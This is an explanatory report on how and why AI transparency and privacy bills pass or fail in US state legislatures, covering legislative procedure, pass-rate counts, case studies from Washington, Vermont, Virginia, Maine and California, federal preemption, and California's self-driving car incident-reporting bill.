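# Why AI Transparency Bills Fail in State Legislatures

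## How a state AI bill becomes law or dies, and how often

An AI transparency bill is a proposed law that requires disclosure about an artificial intelligence system to its users, the public or a government body. A bill may require only a notice that a customer is typing to a machine, or it may require a yearly outside audit of a developer's safety procedures. In the United States most of these bills come from state legislators, since Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute. Nearly every state that held a session in 2026 took up AI bills of some kind, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), written for a technology trade association that is wary of the trend. California, New York and Illinois now have laws on the developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, and *Regulating the Frontier* (2026),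 from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares them. Most other transparency bills die, usually without a recorded vote against them.

### The path and its stopping points

Every state but Nebraska has two legislative chambers, and a bill must pass both with identical wording. It must then avoid a governor's veto or have the veto overridden. At nearly every stage, someone can stop the bill by doing nothing.

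After a member introduces a bill, the chamber's presiding officer or a rules committee chooses the committee that will examine it. Legislators almost never vote on this choice, but it can decide whether the bill passes. The bill may go to a chair who dislikes it, or to two or three committees in turn, each of which takes weeks.

The policy committee is a group of members who handle a subject such as consumer protection or technology. In most states its chair decides which bills get a hearing, and a bill without a hearing goes no further. Colorado's constitution, unusually, entitles every bill to a committee vote. A sponsor who lacks the votes will often ask the chair to postpone the bill rather than lose on the record. Many AI bills stop at this stage. *Despite Narrow Focus, AI Bills Stall in State Legislatures*, by the legislative tracking firm MultiState, reports that legislators in 26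 states introduced 65 bills on AI in insurance in 2025, and that 54 of them had failed to leave their first chamber by the middle of the year. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), written for the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, reports a similar pattern among bills on high-risk AI, meaning systems that play a substantial part in decisions on matters such as jobs, loans or housing. Nineteen of those bills never moved past introduction, and only five got beyond one chamber.

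A bill that would cost the state money then goes to a fiscal committee, in most places the appropriations committee. Transparency bills often do cost money, because a state agency has to receive the reports and the attorney general's office has to enforce the duty. The best-known version of this step is California's suspense file. The appropriations committee of each chamber sets aside bills whose cost passes a fairly low threshold ($150,000 in the Assembly) and decides them all in one sitting, once in the spring and once in August. The chair reads out the results quickly, without testimony or debate. Bills announced as held get no vote, and the rest get one, often with amendments. The official reason for holding a bill is its cost, but the committee doesn't explain its decisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether a bill was too expensive or whether the leadership or a strong lobby wanted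 it gone.

Next, the majority leaders decide whether to call the bill for a vote of the whole chamber. They rarely call a bill they expect to lose, and they may also hold back one that would pass but split their party. Floor time runs short near the end of a session, so a minority that threatens a long debate on one bill can persuade the leaders to drop it to leave time for others.

A bill that passes one chamber must go through the same steps in the second, under different chairs and leaders. Connecticut's SB 2 of 2025, a bill on high-risk AI, passed the Senate but did not get a House vote before the session ended, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. If the second chamber amends a bill, the first must agree to the changes, and like the second chamber, it can decline to act.

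A governor who objects to a bill must generally veto it by a deadline, and usually gives reasons in a public message. In most states, a bill the governor ignores becomes law, but in some, a bill left unsigned after the legislature adjourns dies (a pocket veto). Legislatures can override a veto, generally with two-thirds of each chamber, but rarely succeed. Sponsors also trim bills beforehand, out of public view, to avoid a veto. In New York, a governor may sign a bill in return for a promise that agreed changes will follow (a chapter amendment).

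Opponents can defeat a bill by delaying it past a legislative deadline, while its sponsor has to win at every stage before then. Several legislatures meet for only two or three months. In 2026, Utah's session closed on March 6, Florida's on March 13 and Virginia's on March 14, according to JD Supra's *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026), while California's ran to the end of August. Sessions also have internal deadlines, such as the crossover date by which a bill must leave its first chamber, which fell on May 29 in California.

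Most states have two-year sessions that begin in odd-numbered years, as MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* explains, and in many of them a bill that runs out of time in the first year stays alive in the second. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold one regular session every two years, so a bill that dies there faces a long wait to be reintroduced. Because some bills carry over, any one-year count of failures is provisional. Gluck and colleagues listed three New York bills, on training data, labels for synthetic content and accuracy warnings, among those that had passed only one chamber in 2025. By August 2026 all three had passed both, according to Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's record of bills in five states.

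### What the bills require, and what gives them force

The duties in these bills are of four kinds, and one bill often combines several.

Notice to users is the lightest transparency requirement. Maine's LD 1727, which became law in 2025, requires clear notice wherever a chatbot could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. Other bills require labels on AI-generated images, or notice to people when an algorithm is used to help evaluate their job or loan applications.

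California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks from their models. New York's training-data bill would require developers of generative AI to post a summary of the datasets they used.

Reports to government go to an agency or the attorney general, and the public may never see them. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, gives frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A Massachusetts measure that passed both chambers the same month would allow 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury.

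Independent audits put an outsider between the company and its own account of itself. SB 315 requires one every year.

In 2025, lighter requirements did better than heavier ones. Gluck and colleagues found that notice to users was the most common safeguard in that year's laws on particular uses of AI, and they describe sponsors removing heavier requirements to get bills through. Connecticut's SB 2 passed the Senate only in a reduced form that dealt mainly with transparency, and California's SB 53 left out the outside audits included in an earlier, vetoed bill. Heavier requirements can still become law, though, as Illinois's audit requirement did by the following year.

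Bills also differ in who may enforce them, and often only the attorney general can. A private right of action lets individuals sue the company over a violation, which makes class actions possible and the cost of a mistake much harder to predict. New York's S 1169, on high-risk AI, combined independent audits with a private right of action, and Steptoe lists it as failed. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports that many of the 2026 bills on personalized pricing also include a private right of action.

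Valid federal law overrides state law, so a state AI law can lose its force even after it is enacted. This is called preemption, and it takes three forms. In express preemption, Congress explicitly bars states from legislating on a subject. In field preemption, federal regulation of an area is so thorough that courts infer Congress left no room for state law. In conflict preemption, a state law is invalid because nobody could obey both it and the federal law, or because it obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. The moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have been express preemption.

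### Five outcomes

"Failed" and "enacted" can each describe several different outcomes. Most bills that do not become law stall, meaning the session ends without a deciding vote. Connecticut's SB 2 is a typical example. Majorities vote bills down much less often, because leaders avoid votes they expect to lose. Such defeats happen mostly where the rules force a vote, as in Colorado's committees. Other bills pass both chambers and are then vetoed by the governor, as Virginia's HB 2094 on high-risk AI was in 2025.

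Other bills become law only after being narrowed. Texas's HB 149 was much broader when first proposed than when it reached the governor. Legislatures can also delay or weaken a law after passing it, and courts can block one. Colorado's legislature postponed its 2024 law on high-risk AI from February to June 30, 2026, and then cut it back heavily. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) treats that cutback as part of a near-total collapse of broad rules against algorithmic discrimination. In New York, the National Retail Federation has challenged a requirement that sellers disclose personalized algorithmic pricing, arguing that it violates the First Amendment.

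Counting failed bills overstates how many policies failed, because a policy can advance in another bill. Steptoe marks as failed two Illinois bills, HB 4799 and SB 3312, that would have required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but Illinois has those requirements through SB 315. In Massachusetts, a stand-alone bill on telling consumers that they are talking to a chatbot failed, but a very similar rule passed both chambers as part of an economic development bill.

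### How often AI bills pass

The most useful count for transparency bills comes from Gluck and colleagues, who tracked 210 bills in 42 states in 2025 that could affect private companies and found that 20, or about 9%, were enacted. They counted a bill as enacted once both chambers had passed it. When their report came out in October 2025, governors had signed 11 of the 20 and had yet to decide on the other 9. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, later vetoed at least two of those 9, one on children's chatbots and one on digital replicas of people, so at most 18 of the 210 bills (8.6%) became law.

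The other correction raises the rate. All 20 bills directly affect industry, but the supplement by Gluck and colleagues shows that about 50 of the 210 put no obligation on companies and mostly concerned government. Without those, 20 of about 160 bills passed both chambers, or about 12.5%, which falls to about 11% after the two vetoes. Not all 20 are transparency bills. Arkansas's bill settles who owns AI-generated content, and one of Utah's narrowed an existing disclosure duty.

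Counts of all AI bills are much larger because they include criminal bans on deepfakes, study commissions, school policy and other topics. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* reports 634 bills and 99 laws for 2024, and 1,208 bills and 144 laws for 2025. Introductions nearly doubled while laws rose by less than half, so the pass rate fell. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup advocacy group Engine, reports more than 1,500 bills in 45 states, and Brennen counts 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026. Together these figures give a pass rate of about 7%, which will rise because California and some other states act late in the year. Brennen had counted 121 laws by July 1, 2025, and 159 by that December. MultiState's total for 2025 is 144, because trackers differ on what counts as an AI law.

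The closest evidence comes from a study of rules on labelling and tracing AI-generated content. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) collected 43 legislative texts from January 2022 to January 2025, of which 32 came from 18 states, ten from Congress and one from the European Union. The EU's AI Act and six of the 32 state bills (19%) became law. The paper found that most of the rejected bills failed because a legislative period ended, which automatically kills pending bills. The sample is small and drawn from existing trackers, one of them devoted to deepfakes in elections. Some of the successful bills, such as Wisconsin's A 664, put the duty on political advertisers, who are an easier target than AI companies.

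| Bills counted | Introduced | Enacted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills that could affect companies, 2025 (Gluck and colleagues) | 210 | 20 passed both chambers; 18 at most became law | 9.5%; 8.6% at most |
| The same, only bills that bind industry | 160 | 20; 18 at most | 12.5%; 11% at most |
| All AI bills, 2024 (MultiState) | 634 | 99 | 16% |
| All AI bills, 2025 (MultiState) | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |
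| All AI bills, 2026 to July 1 (Engine; Brennen) | more than 1,500 | 109 | about 7%, incomplete |
| Companion chatbot bills, 2026 to July 1 (Brennen) | more than 100 | 14 | under 14% |
| State content-transparency bills, 2022 to 2024 (Fábrega and colleagues) | 32 | 6 | 19% |

Across all subjects, state legislatures enact very roughly a fifth of the bills their members introduce, but the share varies enormously by state. It is a few percent in New York, where members file bills freely, and well over half in Colorado, where each member may ordinarily introduce only five bills a year. AI bills seem to do worse than average, but not dramatically so, and part of the gap probably has nothing to do with AI. The general average includes budget measures, local bills and technical fixes that nobody opposes. Pass rates also depend on where bills are introduced, so a subject popular with New York's legislators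 will have a low pass rate whatever its merits. CAID (2026), a tracker of Colorado legislation, lists 38 bills with AI as their main subject, of which 13 (34%) had become law by early 2026. That is far above the national rate for AI bills, although it is low for Colorado.

In the raw numbers, Republican bills were roughly twice as likely to pass as Democratic ones. Democrats sponsored about 75% of the bills that Gluck and colleagues tracked, but Republicans sponsored about 40% of those that passed. Some of that gap must come from subject matter. More than two-fifths of the Republican bills concerned government's own use and oversight of AI, compared with about a quarter of the Democratic ones, and fewer companies oppose a bill that regulates an agency.

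### Why the famous vetoes mislead

Vetoes account for a tiny share of failed bills, although the best-known failure in this field is California's SB 1047, a frontier AI bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Of the roughly 190 bills that failed in the 2025 count by Gluck and colleagues, at least three were vetoed, Virginia's HB 2094 and two in California. Fábrega and colleagues note a single veto, in Louisiana, where the governor cited the First Amendment and a need for more study. The parts of Steptoe's tracker that cover consumer protection and developers' duties have 19 entries for Illinois, of which one became law and 18 failed before reaching a veto.

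Vetoed bills also differ from other failed bills because they had already satisfied the committee chairs, the fiscal committees and the leaders of both chambers. Anyone who studies only vetoes will conclude that the governor decides which bills fail, because the sample excludes every bill that someone else stopped. Vetoes are also better documented. A veto has a date, a name and a message with reasons, though the stated reasons may not be the real ones, while a chair who never scheduled a hearing leaves no statement to quote.

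The full set of stalled bills is not a good sample either, because legislators file some bills to please a constituent or make a point, without seriously trying to pass them. The failure of such a bill is little evidence of who opposed it. The informative failures are bills that had a committed sponsor and won votes in at least one chamber before they stalled. Gluck and colleagues list about a dozen of these for 2025, mostly from California and New York.

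## Privacy bills: Washington, Vermont and the Virginia model

Washington State's privacy bill had a committed sponsor and twice passed the state Senate 46 to 1, but it never became law. The disputes that stopped it, mainly over who could sue and whether a weak law is better than none, have since come up in AI bills.

Privacy offers the longest record of state technology bills passing and failing. California enacted the first comprehensive state privacy law in 2018. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's privacy blog, counts 24 such laws, including a Florida statute that applies only to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* (2026) leaves Florida out and counts 23. No state passed a comprehensive privacy law in 2025, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Alabama and Oklahoma Introduce Virginia-Style Privacy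 Laws* (2026), but four did in the first half of 2026.

### What these laws make companies disclose

A comprehensive privacy law covers personal data across most of the economy, while older federal laws each cover a single sector, such as health care or banking. Its basic disclosure is the privacy notice. Vermont's 2026 law requires a company to state in its notice what categories of data it processes and why, which categories it sells, what kinds of third parties buy them, and how consumers can exercise their rights. Consumers can ask for a copy of their data, correct or delete it, and opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising. They can also ask for a list of the third parties that bought it.

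Parts of these statutes already regulate AI. A Vermont company that uses automated profiling to help make important decisions about people, such as whether to approve a housing application, must explain the result on request if feasible. It must also write an assessment of the system's purpose, inputs, outputs and monitoring, which the attorney general can demand in an investigation. Companies in Vermont and Connecticut must say in their privacy notices whether they use personal data to train large language models (ArentFox Schiff, *New State Privacy Laws Signal Growing Partisan Divide*, 2026).

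Companies have usually fought enforcement provisions and limits on data collection harder than they have fought notice requirements. Amazon told reporters in 2021 that it wanted a federal law requiring "transparency about data practices", according to NDTV. Privacy advocates consider disclosure alone inadequate, since a company can continue a practice once it has described it in a policy few people read.

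### Washington: two majorities that could not agree

Senator Reuven Carlyle, a Democrat, sponsored the first Washington Privacy Act, SB 5376, in 2019. The bill borrowed from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, and Microsoft, which is based in the state, supported it. According to *Laboratories of Capture* (Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Issue One, Microsoft's president called legislators and one of its policy directors marked up the draft. The Senate passed the bill 46–1.

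Opposition in the House came mainly from people who wanted a stronger law. The state's American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argued that the exemptions would make the protections ineffective, and opponents also objected that only the attorney general could enforce them (Mondaq, 2019). Consumer Reports' *Washington State Privacy Bill Fails to Advance* (2019) similarly criticizes the bill for letting companies decide whether to honor some consumer choices. House members proposed amendments to cover all for-profit businesses and add a private right of action, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Washington State Fails to Enact Privacy Act* (2019). The House never voted on the bill, which missed an April 17 deadline.

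Private lawsuits were not the only obstacle that year. *Washington Privacy Minors and Data Broker Bills Fail for 2020* (2020), from the Insights Association, a trade group for market researchers, calls facial recognition the biggest dispute of 2019 and says that legislators settled it to activists' satisfaction the following year.

The 2020 bill, SB 6281, therefore shows the fight over enforcement more clearly. The Senate passed a version that only the attorney general could enforce, 46–1, on February 14. The House added a private right of action and passed its version 56–41 on March 6. LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2020) records 52 Democrats and four Republicans in favor. The Senate refused the amendments, the House insisted on them, and a conference committee from both chambers tried to write a compromise. Bainbridge Island Review's *Senate and house dispute kills data privacy bill* (2020) reports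 that the session ended without one.

Democrats controlled both chambers of Washington's legislature, and each chamber had passed a privacy bill. The private right of action only partly explains why the 2020 bill failed, because the bill would have lost its support in the House without it. Consumer groups had concluded that a law without private lawsuits might be worse than no law, partly because a weak law is hard to amend and other states may copy it.

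Carlyle tried again in 2021 with SB 5062, which passed the Senate 48–1. A House committee added a narrower right to sue, which let people seek court orders but not damages. The bill still didn't reach the House floor, and another attempt stalled in 2022.

### Virginia: the bill that spread

Other states passed laws with the same structure as Washington's bill. The Future of Privacy Forum calls this common pattern of state privacy statutes the Washington Privacy Act framework, although most people in the field now call it the Virginia model. Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act became law in March 2021, less than two months after it was introduced. It gives consumers the right to access, correct and delete their data, and to opt out of data sales and targeted advertising. Only the attorney general can enforce it.

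The evidence that industry wrote this law is unusually good. Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections*, a 2021 investigation based partly on confidential company documents, reported that Amazon wrote the bill. The company had raised its political donations in the state tenfold, from $27,750 in 2016 to $277,500 in 2020. Zeng and colleagues add that an Amazon contract lobbyist handed the text to the sponsor, Senator David Marsden.

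They also describe a Senate hearing at which Marsden introduced an expert from the Future of Privacy Forum as someone who was not advocating for any industry. Amazon had referred Marsden to the forum and told him that the company helped fund it. The forum, which also lists Google, Meta and Microsoft as corporate members, published the 2025 count of AI bills by Gluck and colleagues. This corporate support bears on how neutral a witness the forum was in Richmond, but it is no reason to doubt the count, which others can check against legislative records.

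Lobbyists then took the text to other legislatures. The news site The Markup reviewed bills, testimony and lobbying records in more than 20 states after Virginia acted, and found 14 with privacy bills built on Virginia's framework or a weaker one. Zeng and colleagues describe several of them. In Connecticut, the Senate majority leader's 2020 bill included a private right of action and failed. The law that passed in 2022 had no such right. Its sponsor acknowledged it was a compromise shaped in talks with Andrew Kingman of the State Privacy and Security Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. In Utah, a lobbyist for the same coalition helped develop the bill and then testified for it as an adviser on other states' mistakes.

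Legislators did not always accept what the lobbyists offered. Montana's Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican, based his 2023 bill on Connecticut's law, which is stronger than Virginia's. Kingman praised the draft at a hearing but privately urged Zolnikov to abandon the Connecticut approach. Three months later, Kingman argued for that same approach in Maryland. Zolnikov resisted most of the pressure, and the bill became law.

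States also have their own reasons to copy one another. A part-time legislature with few staff saves months of work by starting from a tested text, and local companies would rather follow one set of rules across a region. Outside Virginia, there is evidence that lobbyists took part in drafting and negotiation, but not of what legislators would have passed without them.

No state passed a comprehensive privacy law of any kind in 2025. Zeng and colleagues treat the absence of any new industry-written privacy law that year as a sign that legislators had begun to push back, but Alabama, Oklahoma and Louisiana all adopted versions of the Virginia model in 2026. Alabama's law is in some ways weaker than Virginia's. It requires no risk assessments and exempts businesses with fewer than 500 employees if they do not sell personal data. It also gives companies a permanent 45-day cure period in which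 to fix a violation before the state can seek a penalty.

### Vermont: a veto, and a law two years later

Vermont's legislature went further than the Virginia model in 2024. Its bill, H.121, would have limited companies to collecting the data they needed to provide the service a customer had asked for, a rule known as data minimization. It would also have banned the sale of sensitive data and set design rules for online services that children use. Its private right of action was narrow. In a state of about 650,000 people, it would have let people sue only organizations that processed the data of more than 100,000 Vermonters, according to Seven Days. The Record reported that the House passed the bill 139–3 but that support in the Senate was weaker.

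Governor Phil Scott, a Republican, vetoed the bill on June 13, 2024, the first time any governor had vetoed a comprehensive privacy bill. Scott (2024) gave three reasons in his letter to the legislature. First, he wrote that the private right of action would make Vermont "a national outlier" and more hostile to business than any other state. He conceded that it was narrow but said it would still hurt mid-sized employers and was frightening small ones. Second, he objected to the children's design rules because courts had already blocked a similar California law as a likely First Amendment violation, and he wanted to wait for the outcome. Third, he argued that the bill's complexity and unusual definitions would burden small and mid-sized businesses that already faced new taxes. He urged the legislature to adopt Connecticut's law instead.

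Attorney General Charity Clark replied the next day that the bill came out of years of work with industry groups, nonprofits and small businesses, and that the governor's administration had been almost entirely absent from that work (Vermont Attorney General's Office, 2024).

On June 17, the House voted 128–17 to override the veto, more than the two-thirds it needed. The Senate voted 14–15, six short of the 20 votes required.

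An email that Senator Kesha Ram Hinsdale sent colleagues the night before helps explain the Senate result. According to News From The States, she told them they could not reach 20 votes even if every surviving supporter held firm, because one supporter, Senator Dick Sears, had died that month. She wrote that they had lost seven more votes as senators considered what private lawsuits could mean for Vermont businesses, hospitals, schools and nonprofits. Her email is better evidence than a lobbyist's claim of credit because she was reporting her own side's vote count and the provision that had lost it votes. It also implies that the override would have failed by about one vote even without those seven losses.

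Supporters returned with S.71, which passed the Senate in March 2025 but stalled in the House, where legislators could not reconcile strict consumer protections with their effect on local companies, Connecticut Public (2025) reported. The House passed an amended version in May 2026 with 129 votes in favor, and the Senate accepted the changes three days later. The debate was bitter, and according to Vermont Chamber's *Data Privacy Bill Advances with Significant Changes Following Intense Debate*, the representative who presented the bill for her committee voted against it and then lobbied senators to reject it. The chamber, which represents businesses, was pleased with the result. Scott signed the bill on June 16, 2026.

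The new law has no private right of action. Legislators attached a statement that they would consider adding one if the attorney general's office did not get enough money to enforce the law. As further concessions, they let companies collect data that is reasonably necessary for whatever purposes they have disclosed, a looser limit than the one in H.121, and sell sensitive data if the consumer consents.

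Several provisions changed at once, so Scott's signature does not prove that private lawsuits were the decisive problem in 2024. Two details suggest that they mattered more to him than his other objections. Vermont enacted a separate children's design code in 2025, so that subject was not a permanent obstacle. The 2026 law is still among the broadest in the country, with low thresholds for coverage and a long list of sensitive data, although Scott had complained about breadth and unusual definitions in 2024.

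### California: a veto that a narrower bill answered

The veto of California's bill on opt-out signals had nothing to do with lawsuits. An opt-out signal is a browser setting that tells every website a person visits not to sell or share their data. California already required businesses to honor such signals, but the most popular browsers had no built-in way to send one. AB 3048, by Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, would have required companies to include the option in their browsers (IAPP, 2024) and in mobile operating systems.

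The California Privacy Protection Agency, the state's privacy regulator, co-sponsored the bill. In California, a sponsor is often an outside body that proposes a bill and works to get it passed. TechNet, whose members include Apple and Google, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Consumer Watchdog's *Newsom Touts Regulating Tech While Vetoing Bills Actually Regulating It* criticizes Newsom's claim that most browsers either included the option or allowed a plug-in that did the same job. It argues that Chrome, Safari and Edge, with nearly 90% of the market, had no such built-in setting. That is a fair criticism of the claim, but Newsom's main objection was to the mandate on mobile operating systems. None of the major systems offered the signal, and he thought developers should work out the design before regulators did.

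Lowenthal responded to that objection with AB 566, which dropped mobile operating systems and kept the requirement for browsers. The privacy agency again sponsored the bill, and Newsom signed it in October 2025. The law takes effect in January 2027. It also requires browser makers to explain publicly how the signal works, and it protects them from liability when a website ignores the signal. The browser requirement that Newsom had seemed to call unnecessary in 2024 became law almost intact, but the law leaves out phone apps, where people now spend much of their time online.

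The first bill failed despite the regulator's support. A state agency can supply expertise and answer technical objections, but others in the administration also advise the governor, who need not follow the agency's advice.

### Federal privacy bills and the price of preemption

A comprehensive federal privacy law could preempt the state statutes, and supporters of every serious bill in Congress have disagreed over how far it should. Companies want a federal law to prevent states from setting stricter rules, so that they face one rule nationwide, while most consumer groups want it to set minimum protections that states can add to. Under the companies' approach, Californians could lose protections they already have, while people in states with no privacy law would lose nothing.

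The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 was a compromise that would have preempted most state privacy laws, with a list of exceptions, as Republicans wanted, and created a limited private right of action, as Democrats wanted. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 53–2. California's officials and many of its members of Congress objected that it would weaken their state's law, and Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, did not bring it to the floor. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate commerce committee, thought the enforcement provisions were too weak.

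Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, her Republican counterpart in the House, offered a similar trade in the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, with a stronger right to sue. California's privacy agency opposed its preemption clause. House Republican leaders disliked the private lawsuits, and civil rights groups withdrew their support after the drafters removed protections against discrimination. The House committee canceled a scheduled vote in June 2024, and the bill went no further. Zeng and colleagues attribute both failures to disagreement over enforcement, preemption and the scope of individual rights, which they say industry lobbying made worse.

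House Republicans abandoned the trade in 2026. Their SECURE Data Act would require notices much like those in state law and would preempt every state law related to its provisions, but it has no private right of action. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would enforce it. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reports that members split mostly by party at a subcommittee hearing on June 3. Gus Bilirakis, the Republican who chairs the subcommittee, said that a patchwork of 22 state laws confused businesses and left other Americans unprotected. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the full committee, said the bill would end Maryland's ban on selling sensitive data and Californians' ability to delete their data from all data brokers in one step. (A data broker is a company that trades in personal data about people who are not its customers.)

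Later that month, committee leaders agreed on a children's internet safety bill with some privacy and data broker provisions, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026). There was still no comprehensive federal privacy law by the autumn. Captain Compliance's *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026), from a company that sells compliance software, counts 49 federal privacy bills as of September.

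### Do private lawsuits sink bills?

Lobbyists and many legislators say that a private right of action will kill a privacy bill. The claim has some support. No state has enacted a comprehensive privacy law that lets people sue over violations generally, and California's allows suits only over certain data breaches. Companies have reason to fight such provisions. A 2008 Illinois law on fingerprints and face scans lets individuals sue, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle a single class action under it.

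The claim explains some failures much better than others, however, and several bills with a private right of action have passed.

| Bill | Private right of action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Washington SB 6281 (2020) | In the House version only | Died in conference committee |
| Virginia SB 1392 (2021) | No | Enacted |
| Washington My Health My Data Act (2023) | Yes | Enacted |
| Maine LD 1977 (2024) | Removed in committee | Senate rejected it, 15–18 |
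| Maine LD 1973 (2024) | No | Rejected |
| Vermont H.121 (2024) | Yes, narrow | Vetoed; override failed |
| California AB 3048 (2024) | No | Vetoed |
| Vermont S.71 (2026) | No | Enacted |
| Vermont H.639, genetic testing (2026) | Yes | Enacted |
| California SB 1119, children's chatbots (2026) | Yes | Enacted |

Maine comes closest to a controlled test, because two rival bills came up in the same session. Representative Maggie O'Neil's LD 1977 contained strict data minimization and a private right of action, which a committee later removed. Senator Lisa Keim's LD 1973 followed the Virginia and Connecticut laws, and lobbyists for Meta and the cable company Charter helped with the first draft. StateScoop's *Maine fails to pass ambitious consumer data privacy act* reports that the House passed O'Neil's bill but the Senate defeated it, even without the private right of action, and that the legislature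 rejected Keim's bill the same day.

Removing private lawsuits from the bill evidently did not win over enough of O'Neil's opponents, who also objected to her limits on data collection, which threatened ordinary advertising. The Bangor Daily News (2024) reported that O'Neil blamed L.L. Bean, the Maine clothing retailer. Keim's bill had business support but could not win over legislators who wanted something stronger. As in Washington, each camp could block the other's bill but could not pass its own.

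Maine followed the same pattern. In 2025 the House rejected a bill based on the common state model, 77–70 (Privacy Daily, *Maine Extends Legislative Session Keeps Door Open for Privacy Bill*, 2025). The House approved a stronger bill, LD 1822, in March 2026, but the Senate then added an exemption for political groups working to elect Maine candidates, which Governor Janet Mills said she "wasn't excited" about. In April the House voted the bill down 68–80, according to the Sun Journal, and a last attempt failed by five votes. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that supported the bill, blames the lobbying in *Maine Legislature Fails to Enact Maine Online Data Privacy Act* (2026). State records show that LD 1822 was the most heavily lobbied bill in Maine in both 2025 and 2026.

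The laws that allow private lawsuits are much narrower. Washington's 2023 act protects health data that falls outside medical privacy rules. It passed in the first session after the Supreme Court ended the federal right to abortion, when many Democratic legislators feared that prosecutors would seek such data. Vermont's H.639 applies to companies that sell genetic tests directly to consumers, and until mid-2028 a customer must give the company 30 days to fix a violation before suing. California's SB 1119 lets children who suffer actual harm from a companion chatbot, or their parents, sue the operator. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that every other AI and privacy bill it reviewed from that session left enforcement to state agencies or the attorney general. One of them, SB 690, removed an existing right to sue under part of the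 state's wiretapping law.

The number and kind of possible defendants probably matter more to a bill's chances than the right to sue by itself. In a comprehensive privacy law, that right exposes retailers, banks, hospitals and car dealers, which have employees in every legislator's district. In a law on genetic tests or children's chatbots, it exposes a few companies, most of them based elsewhere, and the people who would sue are easy to sympathize with. If that is right, a private right to sue should be hardest to pass in bills on high-risk AI, which cover any employer or landlord that uses software to screen applicants. A frontier AI bill binds only a handful of developers, so its opponents can call on fewer local businesses to testify.

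## Self-driving cars: crash and incident reporting in California

Even a bill that regulates only a few companies can fail. California's AB 3061 of 2024 would have required makers of self-driving cars to report collisions and other incidents to the state. At the time, about 35 companies had permits to test such cars, and three had permits to run them commercially without a driver. Only the industry's trade association registered opposition to the bill at an April committee hearing, and the Assembly gave it final approval 65–4. Governor Newsom vetoed it, partly because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) was already drafting rules on the same subject. The DMV adopted those rules in April 2026, so they can now be compared with the bill.

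### Who regulates what

In the United States, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate their use. Under a 1966 statute, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for vehicle design and performance and can order recalls. States license drivers, register vehicles, require insurance and write traffic law. In 2016, California's DMV described its role in similar terms and included the testing of autonomous vehicles, according to Automotive Fleet.

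The 1966 statute expressly preempts any state standard that is not identical to a federal standard covering the same aspect of a vehicle's performance. California could not set its own stopping distance for new cars, for example, because NHTSA already has one. In 2024 NHTSA had no standard for how well software must drive, which left states more room to regulate, although conflict preemption could still apply. The DMV's 2026 rules require a two-way voice link for emergency crews and a visual signal that the automated system is on. The law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) warns that federal law may preempt such design requirements.

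Reporting requirements are legally safer than design rules because they don't tell a manufacturer how to build anything. A state can make reports a condition of using its roads. But if the reports reveal a dangerous defect, the state cannot order a redesign and can only restrict the cars or take them off the road.

Supporters of a state reporting bill also have to explain why it is needed when federal rules already require crash reports. NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in June 2021, requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, which a human must supervise (Level 2 on the industry's automation scale). Companies must report serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or send someone to hospital, within five days, and lesser crashes of fully automated vehicles monthly. NHTSA publishes the data, but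 companies can ask it to withhold the written account of the crash, the software version and whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and Tesla has routinely done so.

The Trump administration loosened the order in a revision that took effect in June 2025. Companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash if the only serious consequence was a towed car. They have to report a minor crash involving a fully automated vehicle only if the property damage probably exceeds $1,000. The order rests on NHTSA's power to investigate defects, and the agency can change or withdraw it more easily than a regulation.

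### What AB 3061 would have required

California required companies with a testing permit to report collisions within ten days and disengagements once a year. Disengagements are occasions when the automated system shut off or a person took over for safety. Both duties ended when a company moved to a deployment permit and began regular service. The Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, collected quarterly data on trips, waiting times and incidents. But *AB 3061 (Haney)* (2024), a staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance, found no sign that the DMV reviewed those reports.

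In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. She survived, although the committee's analysis says she died. Cruise did not at first fully disclose the dragging to regulators. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits that month, and NHTSA later fined the company $1.5 million for incomplete reports under the federal order. Supporters of a stronger law could cite what Cruise had concealed, while opponents could answer that regulators had found out and punished the company under existing powers.

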